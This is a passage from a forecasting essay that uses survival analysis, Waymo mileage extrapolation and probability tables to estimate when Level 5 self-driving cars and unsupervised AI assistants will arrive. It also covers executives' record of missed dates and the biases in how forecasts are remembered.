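The three events that happened were 23 months late on average, and none was more than 37 months late. Adding about three years to a company's date would have been enough for those three, but this doesn't account for the predicted events that haven't happened.

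Survival analysis avoids this mistake. Medical researchers developed it for trials that end while some patients are still alive. Each patient counts for as long as researchers observed them, even if their date of death is unknown. The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier method, works as follows for the eight forecasts.

1. After two months Honda delivers. Seven of the eight forecasts are still outstanding, or 87.5 percent.
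2. After 11 months Musk's forecast of 2025 leaves the count, because nobody knows yet what happens to it later. The percentage stays the same.
3. After 30 months General Motors delivers, one of six forecasts left in the count. The outstanding share falls to 87.5 × 5/6, or 73 percent.
4. After 37 months Google delivers, one of five. The share falls to 73 × 4/5, or 58 percent.

The share of forecasts still outstanding has stayed at 58 percent since. The median slip is the point at which that share falls to half, which has not happened for these eight forecasts. The median is probably more than five years, but we can't be more precise.

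The method assumes that a forecast that leaves the count is as likely to come true later as one that remains. That is reasonable for Musk's 2025 forecast but not for a cancelled project. If Ford, Uber and Lyft had left the count when they gave up their self-driving divisions, the share of forecasts still undelivered after 37 months would have been 28 percent instead of 58, making the industry look more punctual. It is better to keep such forecasts in the count as undelivered. The percentages are rough because they come from only eight forecasts about different products.

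No company now gives a date for Level 5. The closest is Tesla's forecast of unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the second quarter of 2027, which covers only areas where its taxis already run. Based on the record above, that has about a 40 percent chance of happening by the middle of 2030. Extrapolating from Tesla's own forecasts gives a similar timeline. Its date was 24 months away in December 2015 and about eight months away in October 2026, so the gap has shrunk by about a month and a half per year. At that pace, unsupervised driving would arrive in early 2032. This estimate uses only two forecasts, but it is a better guide than Tesla's date.

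### Extrapolating from Waymo's miles

Waymo drove about 50.7 million rider-only miles from April to June 2026, an annual rate of 203 million. Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles in 2025, according to the US government's *Traffic Volume Trends*, so Waymo's share is about 0.006 percent. To reach 1 percent, Waymo would have to drive about 164 times as much, which is about 7.4 doublings. At the present rate of roughly 1,000 miles per car per week, it would need roughly 640,000 cars. It had fewer than 4,000 in June.

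How long seven doublings take depends on the growth rate, which is hard to measure. Waymo's total was 96 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz, and over 127 million that September, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). *Waymo* (Chowdhry, 2026) gives 170.7 million for December. Subtracting each total from the next gives the miles driven in each quarter. The table leaves out Atlanta because Waymo (2026) first included it in the March 2026 total, which added miles driven there in earlier quarters.

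| Quarter | Miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 31 million |
| October to December 2025 | 44 million |
| January to March 2026 | About 45 million |
| April to June 2026 | About 47 million |

Waymo's growth was very fast in late 2025 and then almost stopped. A company that drives the same distance every quarter is not growing, though El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) presents 50 million miles a quarter as a sign of strength. Part of the slowdown occurred because Waymo paused freeway rides in May and because these totals exclude its cars in newer cities.

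*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives more recent figures for California. Waymo's miles there nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but rides in September were only 50 percent higher than a year earlier, and 47.9 percent of the quarter's miles had no rider aboard. If we count only miles with a rider, reaching 1 percent of US driving takes almost one more doubling than if we count all miles.

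| Growth continues at the rate of | Per year | Time to reach 1 percent | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's miles in California, to the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 100 percent | 7 to 8 years | About 2033 |
| Waymo's rides in California, September to September | 50 percent | 12 to 13 years | About 2038 |
| SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches over eight years | 38 percent | 16 years | About 2042 |
| Waymo's four older areas, late 2025 to mid-2026 | About 18 percent | 31 years | About 2057 |

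The table includes the rocket because Brooks calls its 38 percent growth rate very high for any complex technology to sustain. Waymo has grown faster than that, but from a small base and for a shorter time. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which would have required even faster growth, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* repeated the target. Waymo's latest figure is just over half that, with less than four weeks left in the year.

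None of these years is a date for Level 5, because miles measure how far a Level 4 service has spread. Waymo could reach 1 percent by putting more cars in warm cities it already serves. The June 2026 edition of *Traffic Volume Trends* reports that about a third of American driving is on rural roads, so a taxi service could even take over every urban mile in the country without driving on a rural road. Conversely, the first 1,000 Level 5 cars would hardly change the driverless share of miles. The extrapolation is useful for a city planner who wants to know when driverless cars will be common on the streets.

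### A range for Level 5, and what would move it

Reliability is a better guide than mileage to when Level 5 will arrive. At Karpathy's pace, Tesla's supervised software of mid-2025 would need five to seven years to match ordinary drivers' crash rate, reaching it between 2030 and 2032. Adding the five years Perrone allows for production and approval gives about 2036. Snow, unmapped roads and the industry's usual delays could push the date later, while recent progress in AI could bring it forward, particularly if AI systems now speed up the engineering.

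| Level 5 arrives by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 percent |
| 2035 | 25 percent |
| 2040 | 50 percent |
| 2050 | 75 percent |

The remaining 25 percent covers arrival after 2050 or never. These numbers are judgements, and another forecaster could defend a median five years earlier or ten years later. They are lower than the formula based on years of trying gives for 2030, because several easier milestones have not been reached, and higher than it gives for 2050, because the cars are improving.

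Some of the most informative observations are due soon:

- **Winter in Denver.** Waymo opened there on 1 September 2026, so this is its first winter of public service in a city with regular snow. If it seldom has to suspend rides, the early dates become more likely.
- **California's freeways.** A second failed fix would be worse news than the ban that Popa reports, since Level 5 cars have to pass roadworks everywhere.
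- **Remote help per mile.** Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or one about every 206 miles. That is much rarer than the "every few miles" Brooks suspects, although the count may leave out advice given to moving cars. But the rate was the same as in the previous quarter. A tenfold fall would be good evidence that the cars are gaining a nine.
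- **A private car that lets its driver sleep on the motorway.** This would be the most important of the four, because a carmaker would be accepting responsibility for cars it cannot call back to a depot.

A forecaster should decide in advance how far each observation would move the forecast. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that somebody sells the motorway car by the end of 2029, and that a sale would raise the probability of Level 5 by 2035 from 25 to 45 percent. If nobody sells one by then, the probability must fall to about 12 percent, because 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 12 is about 25. Raising the forecast after good news but leaving it unchanged after bad news is an arithmetical mistake, and many of the executives who moved their dates back one year at a time seem to have made it.

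### Whether the driving record applies to assistants

The record for assistants is much smaller. Four of the forecasts scored earlier promised software that would handle varied tasks for its user: *Knowledge Navigator* for 2011, Apple's personal Siri for June 2025, and Altman's and Weil's forecasts for 2025. All four missed their dates, even if a supervised assistant counts. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next such forecast comes true on time at (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 17 percent, but four cases are very few. The longer record of self-driving cars could supplement them, but it may not apply to assistants.

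In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that many of his intuitions about AI come from his five years at Tesla. He argued that the gap between a demonstration and a finished product is large in some fields, especially when failure has serious consequences, and he included code that handles people's private data. He also thought software in general was harder than driving in one respect, since driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

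The forecasters also have similar incentives. Karpathy attributed much of the optimism about AI to fundraising and attention-seeking. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, lists some of the dates he was reacting to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI that was "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and Musk expected artificial general intelligence in 2025 or 2026. All three lead companies that raise money to build what they forecast, as did the carmakers' executives who promised robotaxis.

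The first of Patel's several objections was that drivers go years between serious mistakes, a standard nobody sets for a coding agent. Karpathy answered that bad code can very easily break an important system. Patel then conceded that an agent coding all day would do seven years' worth of human work in much less time, so even rare mistakes would come up often.

This exchange has limited relevance, because most assistants don't work under those conditions. Companies have sold coding agents that fail on many tasks, and programmers buy them because a failed attempt does little harm. Brooks says ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using nonexistent functions in Apple's software. He found the error when his program would not build, and lost only some time. A car that detects a lane that isn't there has no such safeguard. The comparison with driving is therefore strongest for actions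 that an assistant can't undo, such as payments and messages, and weak for drafts, searches and code that somebody tests.

Patel's second objection was that a car must react within a fraction of a second, so it can run only a fairly small model, while an assistant can use a much larger one and respond more slowly. Karpathy mostly agreed but added that serving millions of users would also impose limits on speed.

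They came closest to agreeing on cost. Karpathy granted that another robotaxi requires another car, while another copy of an assistant requires only computing time. This difference matters a great deal for how quickly assistants spread, but less for when the first reliable one arrives. Rapid spread also helps developers improve their products, because millions of users can report failures within weeks.

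Finally, Karpathy asked what the equivalents of insurance, liability and hidden remote staff would be for AI systems other than self-driving cars, and what people would do to them that is like disabling a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on it. Later events, such as Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent, support his point that issues outside the technology matter for these systems too.

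The best evidence against a large discount is that AI has reached several milestones early. It matched the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest about 25 years before researchers had expected. Karpathy himself was writing most of his code with agents within months of calling them unhelpful. Brooks's general reply to such arguments is that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming one will keep pace with another. In the terms used for cars, an AI that wins a demanding mathematics contest has only given a demonstration. Coding agents are stronger evidence against a large discount because people pay for them and use them every day.

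### Remembering only the famous failures

Both sides of this argument tend to choose memorable examples, such as Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis, which became a standing joke. Forecasts that come true are soon forgotten. One that came true was Waymo's plan, at the start of 2026, to grow from five American cities to ten during the year. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September.

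Suppose 15 percent of executives' forecasts come true, but a collector is three times as likely to record a given miss as a given success. Only about 6 percent of the recorded forecasts will then be successes, and a list of 18 will contain no successes about 36 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without the bias. Nobody knows whether Brooks's chart has such a bias, but the possibility is another reason to treat 5 percent as the low end of the range.

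The opposite bias affects AI milestones, where people remember the fast progress in mathematics and forget the slow progress in doing laundry. A good protection against both biases is to use lists written before the outcomes were known, such as the surveys by Underwood and by Grace and colleagues. On those lists, tasks done entirely on a computer mostly came sooner than experts expected, and tasks in the physical world mostly came later.

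The driving record therefore justifies moving confident dates for assistants somewhat later, but by much less than for cars. A company's date for an assistant that drafts, searches or writes code needs little correction beyond checking what the company means by it. For an assistant that spends money without asking, adding one to three years seems about right. Apple's 15-month delay falls within that range, and its Siri still doesn't work unsupervised. Software has improved too quickly to justify adding the decade that the record of private self-driving cars might suggest.

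### A range for the unsupervised assistant

The best web agent in Xue and colleagues' test failed 39 of 100 tasks in April 2025. Cutting that to one failure would be an improvement of 1.6 nines. If each nine takes one to two years, as METR's measurements of software agents suggest, an agent could reach that level between late 2026 and mid-2028. But the test did not include a bank account, and shops and banks may be slow to allow agents. Adding one to three years for these obstacles puts most of the probability between 2028 and 2031.

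| An unsupervised assistant arrives by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 percent |
| 2028 | 30 percent |
| 2030 | 60 percent |
| 2035 | 85 percent |

The remaining 15 percent mainly covers the possibility that the models are good enough but banks, shops or insurers still require a person to approve each payment. A product with that restriction would not meet this criterion, however capable it was.

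An independent test of 100 real errands would change this forecast more than any new benchmark score. If there is a 60 percent chance that some product finishes 90 of them by the end of 2027, with its user still approving payments, then that success would justify raising the figure for 2030 to about 75 percent. If every product tested fell short, the figure should drop to about 38 percent. A large bank letting customers' agents make payments without confirmation would also be strong evidence for a higher figure, because the bank would have to expect few enough mistakes that it could cover the losses. A widely reported theft by prompt injection would be evidence for a lower one, especially if companies responded by requiring approval again.
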